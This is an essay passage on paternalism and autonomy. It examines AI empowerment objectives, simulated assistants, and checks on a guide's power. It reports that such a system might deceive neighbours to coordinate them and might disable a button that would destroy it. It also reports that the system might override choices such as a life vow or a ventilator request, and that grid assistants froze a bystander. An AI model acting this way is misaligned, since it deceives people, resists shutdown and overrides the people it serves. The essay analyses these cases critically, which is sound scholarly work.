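The score also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. Suppose Fatima can stay at home or go to a concert. If the guide's model contains only those two states, she has one bit of empowerment with her car keys and none if the guide hides them. If the model also records which of 1,023 seats she takes at the concert, there are 1,024 states, and hiding the keys removes ten bits. But if the model treats all the seats as one state and distinguishes 1,024 records she could play at home, hiding the keys removes only about a thousandth of a bit. A guide that wanted to keep her at home could choose the third model and report, with correct arithmetic, that it had barely affected her freedom.

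So choosing how to describe the world already involves judging which options matter, and people are less likely to notice that judgment there. Some ways of dividing up Fatima's evening are plainly better than others because they separate the things she cares about. But to judge which ways are better, we have to consult her values, and the measure was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Scoring the goals a person could reach

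Heitzig and Potham (2026) make a more careful proposal in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI system starts from a list of possible goals and a model of how a person would behave if she had each one. Each goal is defined as the set of states in which it would count as achieved. The system is not told which goals people actually have and does not try to infer them.

For each goal, the system works out a capability *C* between 0 and 1. If the goal already holds, *C* is 1. Otherwise it is the expected value of *C* at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. *C* is therefore roughly the probability that she would achieve the goal if she tried, marked down for delay. Her individual power *I*, in bits, combines her capabilities across all the goals:

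*I* = log<sub>2</sub> Σ *C*<sup>ζ</sup>

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms, one of which says that making an easier goal more certain, at the equal expense of a harder one, increases a person's power. That requires ζ to be greater than 1, and they recommend 2. These are some results for ζ = 2, ignoring delay:

| What the person can achieve | Σ *C*² | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One goal for certain | 1 | 0 |
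| Two goals, whichever she chooses, for certain | 2 | 1 |
| Four goals, each with *C* = 0.5 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 |
| Two goals, each with *C* = 0.5 whatever she does | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | −1 |

The third row could describe a woman choosing between two training schemes. One sends its graduates to Leeds or York at random, and the other sends them to Bath or Exeter. Her ordinary empowerment is one bit, because her choice halves the possible destinations. Heitzig and Potham's measure subtracts a bit for the remaining uncertainty, so she scores 0 bits, the same as someone with no choice. That seems too low, since she can choose between the north and the south of England. But the measure could also count the goals "somewhere in the north" and "somewhere in the south", each of which she can achieve for certain. Adding them would raise her score to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits.

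Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score if it splits some goals into many more variations than others, and that someone could exploit this. They suggest treating every state in the model as a goal, which removes the separate list but makes the score depend on how the model divides up states. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), they warned that goals made of single states would not behave well when someone refines the model.

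Heitzig and Potham's measure improves on empowerment by allowing for people's mistakes. A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. In their model, a person with many options often picks the wrong one, so beyond a certain number, more options reduce her power. The best number is about (*e*<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she picks what she wants. With ζ = 2, the best number is about 19 for a person whose β is 3, about 6 if her β is 2, and about 2 if it is 1.

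This is sensible advice for designing a menu, but it means the system offers fewer options to people it rates as worse at choosing. Quong would recognise the negative judgment about their competence, so the system can be paternalistic even though it is neutral about their goals and the options on the menu.

The measure also counts what people can do with the system's help. The pupils who used an ordinary chat interface would have scored well on it during practice, when the interface helped them solve more problems. Their weaker exam results would matter only if the system predicted that they would have to work without it. Heitzig and Potham propose making the system assume that it may stop working at any moment, which gives it a reason to avoid making people dependent. Their intuition, which they have not proved, is that such a system would teach people useful skills.

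### Adding up several people's power

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

*P* = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξ*I*</sup>

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets how much the system dislikes inequality. A person with very little power adds a lot to the sum, and a very powerful person adds almost nothing. With ξ = 1, two people who have one bit each give *P* = 0. If the system took away one person's only bit and gave the other ten bits, *P* would fall slightly below zero. No gain to the second person, however large, could make up for it.

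This protects a person's last bit from being taken for one other person's gain, but not for the gain of several. Suppose three people have one bit each. With ξ = 1, taking the only bit from one of them raises *P* if the other two each end up with more than two bits. A higher ξ raises the number of people who would have to gain, without making the protection absolute. Feinberg's sovereignty over one's own life does not give way however many others would gain. A guide that maximises *P* instead treats choice as something to distribute fairly, so it could still override one person to increase the choices of others.

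Heitzig and Potham accept that their system might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave if this helped them coordinate. For example, it might tell each of several neighbours that all the others have agreed to help clean a river, and the lie might well get the river cleaned. They suggest adding a penalty for gaps between what people believe and what the system predicts. The penalty would discourage such lies, but it would not follow from the measure of power.

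### The choice that ends other choices

A guide that cares about people's future power may want to stop them from giving that power up. Heitzig and Potham argue that their system would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order but would eventually obey. In their example, a person makes mistakes 10% of the time and discounts each step by 1%, and the system does best by asking once before acting. Asking raises her chance of getting what she wants, after the discount, from about 0.89 to 0.96.

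But the proof assumes that the system cares only about her power at the present moment, and the example gives the system no option to refuse. The formulas also apply to a case without those assumptions. Suppose Jill can be an engineer, a teacher or a farmer, and can change her mind every year. She can also join a convent by taking a vow that binds her for life. She can reach any of these four goals with certainty, so she has two bits of power. Her power falls to log<sub>2</sub> 3, about 1.58 bits, if the guide closes the convent to her, and to zero once she takes the vow.

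For one person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty set to 1, maximising long-term power means minimising the sum of 2<sup>−*I*</sup> over the years. Each year contributes 1/4 while the convent is open to Jill, 1/3 if the guide has closed it, and 1 after she takes the vow. Each year counts for 90% of the one before. Closing the convent for good gives a total of 3.33. If the convent stays open and the guide thinks there is a 1% chance each year that Jill will take the vow, the expected total is 3.12, so the guide leaves it open. If the chance is 5%, the expected total is 4.83, so the guide closes it.

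The break-even point is about 1.4% a year. If the guide is more patient and values each year at 99% of the one before, the break-even point falls to about 0.13%. The guide would therefore let Jill keep the option of a vow only while it was nearly sure that she would not take one. It would also refuse Mr. R.'s request to disconnect his ventilator.

Heitzig and Potham also expect their system to give people the means to harm themselves only if it estimates that they most probably won't. They prove that, for most parameter values, the system would disable a button that destroys it, while usually leaving people able to pause it. Destroying the system would end its help permanently, much as the vow rules out Jill's other careers.

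A guide with this objective would refuse to help with Mill's slavery contract, as most people would want. It would also stop Jill from entering the convent, because the measure counts how much future choice each decision removes, not why Jill wants that life. Any view that treats autonomy as a goal to maximise has the same difficulty.

Several changes to the guide might let Jill enter her convent. The guide could stop considering the future, but then it would not object to the slavery contract either. It could use long-term power only as a limit, refusing any choice that reduces that power, but the vow would break that limit. The most promising change, which Heitzig and Potham suggest for a future version, is to let the system learn what a person actually wants and give those goals more weight. If the guide were convinced that Jill wanted the religious life above all, it would no longer treat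 her achieving that goal as a loss of power. But it would then have to decide what Jill really wants and how sure to be, which would raise the doubts about inferring someone's true wishes again.

### Bystanders on a grid

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how a guide affects people it isn't trying to help. They simulated five-by-five grids containing walls, movable boxes and three agents. A user and a bystander each pursued their own goal, which moved whenever they reached it. An assistant learned to help the user, either by increasing the user's effective empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and acting on it. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

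The bystander lost influence in between 27% and 96% of the generated worlds, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trying to achieve. There were 100 worlds for each kind of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
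| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two aims gave clearly different results only for the more capable assistants in the last two rows, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant's planning assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

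In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them back, and it ended up on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. This counts as a loss because the assistant is compared with one acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. One could reasonably say that the assistant failed to help the bystander but took nothing away, so some of the percentages depend on what the assistant is compared with.

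Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, giving the two equal weight. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The researchers point out that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be.

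These results show that an assistant can reduce bystanders' influence without aiming to harm them, and that its objective affects how often this happens. They can't show how often it will happen among real people. A grid of 25 squares is crowded, and the percentages depend on how the researchers scattered the boxes. The simulated people followed fixed rules, so they could not complain, make a deal or leave. The grid also makes empowerment look easier to measure than it is, because the designers had already defined a state as the positions of everyone and everything. Measuring empowerment in ordinary life would require deciding which situations count as the same state, such as whether two evenings at home do.

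### Programmers and predictable choices

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well but then keep writing, making decisions the programmer wanted to make. The researchers reasoned that when a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them herself gives her little influence over the result. An assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

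To train the coding assistant, the researchers took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely each possible continuation was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold. This method doesn't require human ratings or a guess about the programmer's purpose. It doesn't measure empowerment directly, but under certain assumptions, the unpredictability of the next piece of text gives a rough upper limit on the effective empowerment of writing it.

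In simulations, a second language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Training the assistant in this way raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over assistants trained only to continue the text. In a double-blind study, 18 people each worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, the trained one and an untrained one that could suggest only short passages. Of these people, 78% said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. More people found its suggestions relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

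The study is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right time, although the sample was small and all the tasks were competition problems. Its measures were closer to convenience than to how much a person can choose. It did not test whether people could write a wider range of programs with the assistant, or whether using it made them better or worse at programming on their own.

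Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to assistants that detect when someone would predictably take an action and take it for them. In programming, predictability is a fair guide to what a person would gladly hand over, because much of a program is routine, but it can be a bad guide elsewhere. Fatima buys a ticket whenever her favourite band is in town, and a devout Jehovah's Witness refuses blood every time a doctor offers it. Both choices are predictable, but Fatima might not mind if an assistant bought the ticket, whereas the Witness would want the doctor to ask him.

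## Whether capacity-building rules are circular

A guide who counts a person's options must still decide which options matter. The capacity-building rule, which requires the guide to strengthen the person's ability to decide, looks more promising because the guide can then leave decisions to that person. But the rule restrains the guide only if people can tell what counts as that ability, whose ability it is, and when someone has enough of it. Critics can object at each of these points that the rule is circular.

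Suppose Tom inherits a large sum at nineteen and has never handled money. A guide controls the account. It may overrule him only to build his ability to manage the money himself, and it must hand the account over once he can. Tom wants to spend a third of the money to start a theatre company, which the guide thinks is foolish.

### Three charges

The definition charge is about what "capacity" means.

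1. The guide may overrule Tom only to build his capacity to manage money.
2. To have that capacity is to be able to make good decisions about money.
3. The guide's own view of the good settles which decisions are good.
4. So the guide may overrule Tom whenever this makes him likelier to choose what the guide favours.

If this is right, Tom's wish to start a theatre company shows that he isn't ready, and the rule permits everything that strong paternalism permits. Anyone following the rule would then repeat the assessor's mistake of inferring incapacity from a refusal.

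The weak step is the claim that capacity means making good decisions. Wald, in a master's thesis in philosophy at McMaster University, argues that any theory of autonomy must allow people to be autonomous and wrong. We appeal to autonomy mainly to explain why others should let someone live by values they think mistaken. A person who counts only correct choices as autonomous has in effect concluded that autonomy doesn't matter. Francis Schrag's *The Child in the Moral Order* quotes Isaiah Berlin's related warning that, with enough manipulation of the definition of man, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes". The guide can avoid the charge of circularity by asking whether Tom understands what a theatre costs, can compare that with other uses of the money, and can keep to a budget.

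Even then it has to choose between definitions of autonomy. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) distinguish autonomy as independence, which for adolescents means relying less on their parents and deciding more for themselves, from autonomy as volition, which means acting willingly. Suppose Tom asks the guide about every purchase because he thinks this is wise. He has plenty of volition but little independence. A guide that promotes volition would leave him alone, while one that promotes independence would push him to stop asking, even though neither has any opinion about theatres.

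The origins charge is about where Tom's values come from.

1. Tom directs his own life only if he acts on values that are his own.
2. A value is his own only if he accepted it in the light of other values that were already his own.
3. His earliest values came from his parents and teachers, before he could judge anything.
4. So none of his values is his own, and a guide that tries to make him self-directing can only replace some outside influences with others.

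The judging charge would apply even if everyone agreed on what capacity is and where it comes from.

1. The guide may overrule Tom only while he lacks capacity, and only in ways that build it.
2. The guide decides whether he lacks capacity and whether it is building any.
3. A rule restrains someone only if something besides their own verdict can show that they have broken it.
4. So the rule does not restrain the guide.

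Schrag imagines a society called Namuh with an inferior class, the D's, who seem to stand for children. Its defenders could hold that the right to freedom is inviolable and still govern the D's by denying that the D's are fully human. Real helpers may do something similar without meaning to. Ellerman reports Ivan Illich's complaint that professionals such as doctors, teachers and social workers keep finding new needs to meet, and that the people they serve learn to be helpless.

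### Teaching people to think for themselves

Philosophers of education have long worried about a version of the origins charge. In his 1922 lecture *The Socratic Method*, Nelson (1929) asked how teachers could use outside influences to produce someone whom outside influences do not determine. Gilbert Ryle asked how a teacher can "dragoon his pupil into thinking for himself" (quoted by Ellerman). David Korten, who wrote about economic development, found the same difficulty in aid, where helpers need influence over people to build those people's control over their own lives.

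Ryle argued that a teacher cannot force a pupil to think for himself. He thought we half believe the teacher must do so because we picture teaching as putting facts into pupils for them to repeat. Nelson distinguished between stimulating a mind from outside and determining what it concludes. Ellerman illustrates the difference with speech. Two people can hear the same sentence and only one of them understand it, so the understanding must come partly from the listener.

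Nelson worked hard to stimulate his students without telling them anything. He never answered a philosophical question, and if nobody asked one, he waited. When students complained that they didn't know what he wanted, he told them he wanted nothing. One of his ethics seminars spent a semester on the question "Is it not stupid to act morally?" and agreed only that it was badly put.

But Nelson still decided which questions the group pursued. In a logic seminar, his students argued for the existence of a "lamp in general" that had all the essential features of every particular lamp. Nelson asked whether it ran on gas, electricity or kerosene. They ignored him for hours, then came back to the question and saw that no lamp could run on all three. He had not told them so, but he must have had a fair idea of where the question would lead. A guide that could predict exactly what each question would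 make Tom think could settle his conclusions without asserting anything. Nelson's distinction therefore depends partly on the teacher being unable to predict the student's thinking too well.

Nelson also admitted that his method works only with students who have strong wills, which they must have got from their earlier education. That moves the paradox back to childhood, and R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, took up this version of it. Small children cannot follow reasons, so they must, in his words, "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Peters thought this was possible because some habits leave room for intelligence. A girl who always takes her shoes off at the door may do it as a reflex, but if she knows that it keeps the floor clean, she can also see when there is no point in doing it.

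Abdullayeva (2020), in *Educating for Autonomy*, objects that Peters has explained only half of what autonomy requires. Intelligent habits make someone competent, but they do not make her aims her own. For example, a man brainwashed into wanting an expensive car may still save up for it and compare offers skillfully.

### Feinberg's open future

Feinberg discusses the origins charge in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), where he argues that children hold some adult rights "in trust". A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off his legs would already be violating his right to do so later. Adults can also close off a child's choice of religion or career in advance, so Feinberg thinks they owe it to the child to keep such options open until he can choose.

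Feinberg's main example is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which the United States Supreme Court sided with Amish parents who would not send their children to school after the eighth grade, when they were about fourteen. Chief Justice Burger worried that if the state required two more years of school, it would be shaping the children's religious future in place of their parents. Feinberg replied that the point of intervening would be to let the children shape that future themselves.

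That reply assumes that the children can. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's statement of the difficulty. An adult needs a self to determine his own life, but to have made that self he would have needed an earlier one, and so on without end. A second paradox is that if a child's good is to fulfil his own interests, parents cannot simply aim at it, because they help to decide which interests he will have.

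Feinberg thinks both paradoxes rest on an exaggeration. They assume that a child starts with no character at all and that only someone with a finished character can determine anything, and neither is true. His account of what happens instead goes roughly like this:

1. A newborn already has tendencies, from heredity and very early experience.
2. Parents have to respond to these tendencies, so the child has a little influence on his own upbringing from the start.
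3. The slightly more formed child who results has slightly more influence on the next stage.
4. By adulthood, his character comes partly from outside influences and partly from a long series of earlier selves, each less complete than the one after it.

Suppose Fatima banged saucepans at two, so her parents bought her a drum. At seven she asked for lessons, and at twelve she gave up scales and joined a band. She never decided, as a fully formed person, to become someone who loves loud music. But her own choices played a growing part in it, and by the end it is reasonable to call the love of music hers.

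Feinberg in effect denies that a value can be someone's own only if she accepted it in light of values that were already hers. The philosopher Robert Noggle calls this condition the "ab initio requirement" (Latin for "from the beginning"), and Abdullayeva reports that he rejects it too. Wald explains how one might reject it by analogy with life, which arose from matter that was not alive. Perhaps autonomy can likewise arise from influences that nobody chose. In *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), Noggle compares addictions and implanted desires to a usurper who seizes power from inside a state. For the comparison to work, the person must have goals, values and beliefs for the addiction to usurp, but she need not have chosen those goals and values herself.

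The requirement is also too strong. If an unchosen starting point rules out later autonomy, then nobody is autonomous, and a child whose parents taught her to ask questions is no more autonomous than one whose parents beat her for asking. Few people who object to indoctrination can accept that conclusion.

Feinberg's answer to the paradox seems right to me, and it also has a practical use. Murdoch points out that if parents override a child's early tendencies and keep other influences away, the child may contribute less and less at each later stage. So we can ask how much the child contributed to any given upbringing. But her contribution can't be the only test, because a sect could respect a child's natural timidity, build on it at every step, and turn her into an adult who never questions anyone.

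The account may not support a *right* to an open future. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum objects that respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may have it today, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A small child does not yet have any autonomy to respect in this way. If Millum is right, the reason to build a child's capacity is that having it will be good for the child, which treats autonomy as a goal rather than a constraint.

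Adults who want to change their values face a similar puzzle. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If a woman's new values follow from her old ones, she has only worked out what she already was, but if they don't, the change was not her own doing. Callard answers that someone trying to acquire a value takes her standard from the person she hopes to become. A woman who works at listening to opera before she enjoys it is trying to hear it as her future self would, and getting better at it.

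A guide could abuse this idea by claiming to speak for the later self. But on Callard's account, the woman herself has to work to understand that self, and teachers and friends only assist. If a guide had decided for Tom that he should become a prudent investor, it could not say that it was merely helping him become the person he wanted to be.

### A short list of useful abilities

The guide might restrict itself to abilities that help with almost any aim. Whether Tom founds a theatre or buys bonds, he will need to do arithmetic, read a contract and notice when someone is cheating him. This answers the definition charge well, since none of these abilities favours the guide's choice over his. It also weakens the judging charge, because anyone can test Tom's arithmetic, but it does not explain how Tom's aims came to be his own.

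The difficulty is in deciding what goes on the list. Millum separates four things that an upbringing can affect:

- capacities, which a person needs in order to exercise rights at all
- skills, such as speaking a language or playing an instrument
- options, which also depend on things like money
- preferences, including moral and religious values

A right that protected only the capacities would be hard to dispute, but it would settle little, because people mostly argue about the other three. A right to every skill and option the future adult might want would be impossible to satisfy, since a child who spends her afternoons practising the violin cannot also spend them playing football or learning Arabic. Most writers want something in between, a "reasonable range" of skills and options. Millum replies that somebody then has to decide which ones are reasonable, and that Feinberg's argument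 gives no way to decide. *No right to an open future* goes further and argues that talk of an open future only hides the considerations that matter, such as the child's interests.

Amish parents could raise this objection by saying that their children learn to farm, build and look after one another, and that two more years of school would mainly teach what people need in order to leave. They would be partly right, because a list of capacities that includes the ability to question one's religion is not neutral between a life of inquiry and a life of faith, though it is useful to a child who may want to choose.

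Still, this is a much smaller value judgment than the one alleged in the definition charge. To insist that Tom learn arithmetic, a guide has to think arithmetic is worth some of his time, but it doesn't need a view about theatres.

### Judging how a person came to choose

Another proposal is to consider only how people acquired their aims, not what the aims are. If it worked, it would answer the definition charge and supply the test Feinberg's account lacks for telling a good upbringing from the sect's.

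John Christman's theory, which Wald sets out in detail, is the best-known version. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be unimpaired, minimally rational and free of self-deception. A man who is secretly hypnotised into wanting to assassinate the president fails the test because he would have resisted if he had known, while a smoker who asks a hypnotist to help her quit passes. Recruits who notice themselves coming to love a cult leader and do not resist may still fail if the cult has kept them short of food and sleep. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, likewise holds that authentic values must have a history free of coercion and manipulation.

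Wald applies Christman's test to early childhood. A two-year-old has no standards by which to accept or resist her upbringing. If we use the standards she will have at twenty, we judge her upbringing by standards it helped form, as we would for the child raised in a cult who later approves of its restrictions.

Christman requires that a person's later acceptance of her upbringing not simply result from that upbringing. Wald doubts that the acceptance can be independent enough. The person might discover, from evidence that her parents did not control, that her school punished pupils for independent thinking. But to conclude that she should have resisted, she has to care about independent thinking, and her past shaped that value too.

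*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* concludes that no procedure of rational reflection can make someone autonomous. Undemanding procedures count some people as autonomous who plainly aren't, while demanding ones exclude some who plainly are. The paper proposes instead that actions are autonomous when they flow from a person's substantive commitments. That may be a better account of autonomy, but it is not much use for checking a guide that helped shape those commitments.

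As a complete theory, the process test is still open to the origins charge. A rougher version may be good enough to restrain guides. Outsiders would check whether the guide lied to Tom, punished him for disagreeing, kept him from sleeping, or cut him off from people who live differently. Somebody has to decide what belongs on this list, and a strict religious parent might object to the last item. But outsiders can check all of these things without judging whether Tom chose well or relying on the guide's word.

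### Handing over decisions

Nelson wanted a pupil's self-guidance to gradually replace the teacher's supervision, and Feinberg's account of growing up suggests the same policy. The guide lets Tom make small decisions, then larger ones, so that more and more of what forms him is his own doing. This is probably the best practical answer to the origins charge. Whether it also answers the judging charge depends on how the guide decides which decisions to hand over.

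An invented model makes the dependence easier to see. Its numbers are made up and do not come from any study. Tom's competence starts at 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each decision he makes for himself closes 20% of the remaining gap, so after *n* decisions his competence is

*c* = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>

The guide must release him when it rates his competence at 0.8 or higher. Suppose the guide also counts disagreement with its own judgment as error, which makes every rating 0.25 too low.

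| Decisions Tom has made | His competence | What the biased guide reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

An unbiased guide would release Tom after five decisions, but the biased guide never will, because even perfect competence would give a reading of only 0.75. A smaller error delays his release. Tom needs eight decisions if the readings are 0.1 too low, and eighteen if they are 0.19 too low. If they are too low by 0.2 or more, the guide will never release him.

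An accurate guide can also keep him dependent. If it makes every decision until he is ready, he gets no practice and his competence stays at 0.5. Each year the guide tests him and correctly finds that he cannot manage his own money, but its own policy produced that result.

Tom's one way out of the biased guide's control is to learn to say whatever it would say. The guide will then find no disagreement to count as error, and it will release him. Such a guide would release only the people who had come to agree with it. That is the outcome the definition charge predicts, and it would occur even if the guide's written definition of capacity never mentioned which choices were good.

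The model leaves out a great deal, including that people also learn by watching others and that Tom's first decision might lose him the whole inheritance. So a guide that hands over decisions gradually must still judge how large a mistake to let him make for practice, and how much competence is enough. No measurement of Tom could determine which competence threshold to use. With a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.8, he would lose three more decisions even under an unbiased guide.

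### Histories the guide has not touched

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about advanced AI, has proposed a way to specify what someone would decide without the guide's influence. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he considers a superintelligent system that could change a person so fundamentally that their later requests would not be good evidence of what they wanted.

Nesov starts with every history that a person, Tom, could live through, under every possible influence. What Tom does in any one history depends on what happens to him there, but the whole collection depends only on Tom, since it already contains every influence. Nesov then excludes the histories in which something rewrites Tom's brain, or in which a superintelligence or a very skilful swindler steers him. Tom's decisions in the remaining histories, taken together, are the standard for what he would legitimately decide.

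Someone has to decide which histories are legitimate and how to combine them. Nesov would leave this mostly to Tom's decisions inside the histories, "giving some sort of fixpoint". A fixpoint is something a procedure returns unchanged. Here it would be a set of histories in which the Toms, if asked which histories are legitimate, would pick that same set.

The proposal is a clever answer to the origins charge. It relies on what does not depend on any particular influence, so it does not need a Tom whom nothing has influenced. In principle it also meets the judging charge, because any history the guide interfered with would not count.

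One problem is that the procedure may have several fixed points. Suppose Tom has only two kinds of possible history, one in which he goes to an ordinary school and one in which a strict sect brings him up. The schooled Toms accept only school histories because they think the sect brainwashes children, and the sect's Toms accept only sect histories because they think schools corrupt children. Each set of histories is therefore a fixed point, and the procedure cannot choose between them. One could exclude the sect's histories at the start because they involve indoctrination, but then somebody other than Tom has judged what counts as indoctrination. Others would also have to decide how many histories must agree and how much each should count.

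The other problem is that, in practice, only a superintelligence could work through the histories, so people would have to take its word for the result, as they would with Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The objection about judging would then apply to its report, even if it does not apply to the histories.

A commenter on the essay objected that a superintelligence would undermine people's freedom in a different way, because they would defer to it and stop developing skills such as controlling their own urges. Nesov replied that he was answering a different worry, that human decisions would become unnecessary. He thinks they remain necessary because nothing can follow Tom's decisions without working out how Tom would decide. That reply is fair, but the commenter's objection is important if the idea is used in a capacity-building rule, because the Toms who decide are hypothetical. The actual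 Tom could sit idle, at 0.5, while the guide carried out the hypothetical Toms' wishes.

### Evidence from outside

Tom's competence depends on which decisions the guide lets him make, and the guide chooses which ones to allow based on his competence. This isn't a problem in itself. Driving lessons work the same way, and most learners end up able to drive.

A capacity-building rule is viciously circular when the guide bases its view of Tom only on its view of good choices, and nothing Tom does could count against either. If some result that the guide doesn't control could show that it is wrong, the guide can use each view to correct the other over time. Similarly, two clocks that people set only by each other will always agree, whatever the time is, but if somebody can also see the sun, a difference between the clocks is a reason to look up and correct one.

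Results like this are easy to get if Tom is allowed to make some decisions regardless of what the guide thinks of him. Before he takes over the household bills, the guide writes down how often it expects him to go wrong. Suppose his competence is his chance of getting a decision right when the result is clear, such as whether he kept enough in the account for the rent. After five decisions, the biased guide expects him to get about 41 in every 100 wrong, but he gets about 16 wrong, and the gap reveals the bias. A bank statement can't show whether a theatre company is a better use of money than bonds, but the guide should not have been judging that sort of question.

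The guide may not want to look at the result, or may explain it away, so it helps if someone else checks it. Feinberg gives this role to the courts. As *Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes his view, a trustee protects the child's future rights partly against the child and presumably also against the parents, and an impartial court tries to send the child into adult life with as many opportunities as possible.

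An outside judge is the most direct answer to the judging charge, but only if the judge has independent evidence. An accountant who reviewed Tom's case from the guide's files would get 0.59, as the guide did. An accountant who gathered fresh evidence but shared the guide's opinion of theatres might get the same result, so an outside judge does little about the definition charge without something like the short list of abilities. Even an impartial judge has values. Feinberg's court prefers more opportunities to fewer, and in *Yoder* Chief Justice Burger gave a community's wish to hand on its way of life more weight than Feinberg would have.

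Mill's rule for adults doesn't require anyone to judge their competence. Godwin notes that Mill thought paternalism impermissible even towards adults who are as incapable of governing themselves as children are. Their status as adults protects them, and a guide can misjudge that less easily than competence. A rule that gave Tom his money at twenty-one would work the same way. It would release some people who cannot cope and hold back others who could have managed years earlier, and whoever sets the age has to decide which mistake is worse. If the guide had never let Tom practise, he would take over the account with a competence of 0.5. But a guide that knew the date and cared how Tom got on afterwards would have a good reason to start letting him make decisions at nineteen.

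## Who decides when guidance ends

Suppose Tom's guide has never refused him anything. When he asked for a third of his inheritance to start a theatre company, it thought the idea was foolish but gave him the money anyway. It could have refused, though, and nobody could have made it pay. Most objections to paternalism do not apply to this guide, because it has never overridden Tom, lied to him or taken over his judgment.

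The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, has an argument that does apply. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A prisoner cannot make himself free by learning to enjoy prison. So it is not enough for freedom that the option a person prefers is open. The others must be open too.
2. Suppose that every door is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. Then people go through only because he lets them.
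3. So the doorkeeper has the final say over where they go, even if he never shuts a door.
4. So people choose freely only if nobody has the power to interfere with their choice at will.

Besides the slave with a kindly master, Pettit mentions a husband whose society gives him legal powers over his wife. He may never use these powers, and may even wish he did not have them, but she can do as she likes only while his goodwill lasts.

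Pettit calls such a power "arbitrary", meaning unchecked rather than unfair. Tom's guide could have a good reason for every decision and still hold arbitrary power over him.

Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees and depends on how easily and safely one person could interfere with another. This is his reply to the objection that almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else. A strong stranger could push Tom into a canal this afternoon, but he would probably go to prison, and it would be odd to call him Tom's master. On Pettit's view, people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. So a check on a guide must make interference too risky for the guide to do on a whim, but it does not have to make interference impossible.

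Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends this view against Niko Kolodny, who thinks being made inferior to another person is the more serious wrong. As Pettit describes Kolodny's account, this inferiority depends partly on people's attitudes. The stronger party could apparently end it by refusing to use or welcome the power, and the weaker by refusing to submit, but neither refusal would end domination. If an uncle could have emptied Tom's account at any time, Tom was less free at nineteen than he thought, even if he only learned of the uncle's power at forty. Kolodny may be right about what hurts most in such relationships, but Pettit's account is more useful for deciding when guidance should end, because Tom cannot rely on a guide's promise not to use its power.

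### What would count as a check

Pettit judges a government by whether people who lose from a decision can regard it as tough luck, rather than as the work of someone hostile or indifferent to them. He thinks they can if they share control over the decision-makers equally with everyone else. Some of the arrangements he recommends for states would also help Tom.

Tom could have the right to appeal a refusal to someone able to reverse it. He would need information from a source other than the guide, and Pettit wants governments to have independent statistics and budget offices for the same reason. A reviewer could also examine the guide's decisions at regular intervals, which would protect Tom even if he were too timid to complain. Pettit would have officials openly appoint such reviewers for a narrow task, because elected reviewers would be tempted to please their supporters.

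A time limit would end the guide's authority on a set date unless somebody renewed it. How much this helps depends on who has the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, Tom goes free if the guide has to prove that he isn't ready, but stays under guidance if he has to prove that he is. The time limit does little for him if the burden is his.

Tom might also be able to leave by moving his money to another guide or managing it himself. Leaving does not require anyone to judge who was right. Pettit counts divorce laws among the protections against domination, and they can help even a wife who stays, because her husband knows she could leave. But a wife with no money of her own may have nowhere to go, so Pettit also wants the state to guarantee people basic resources.

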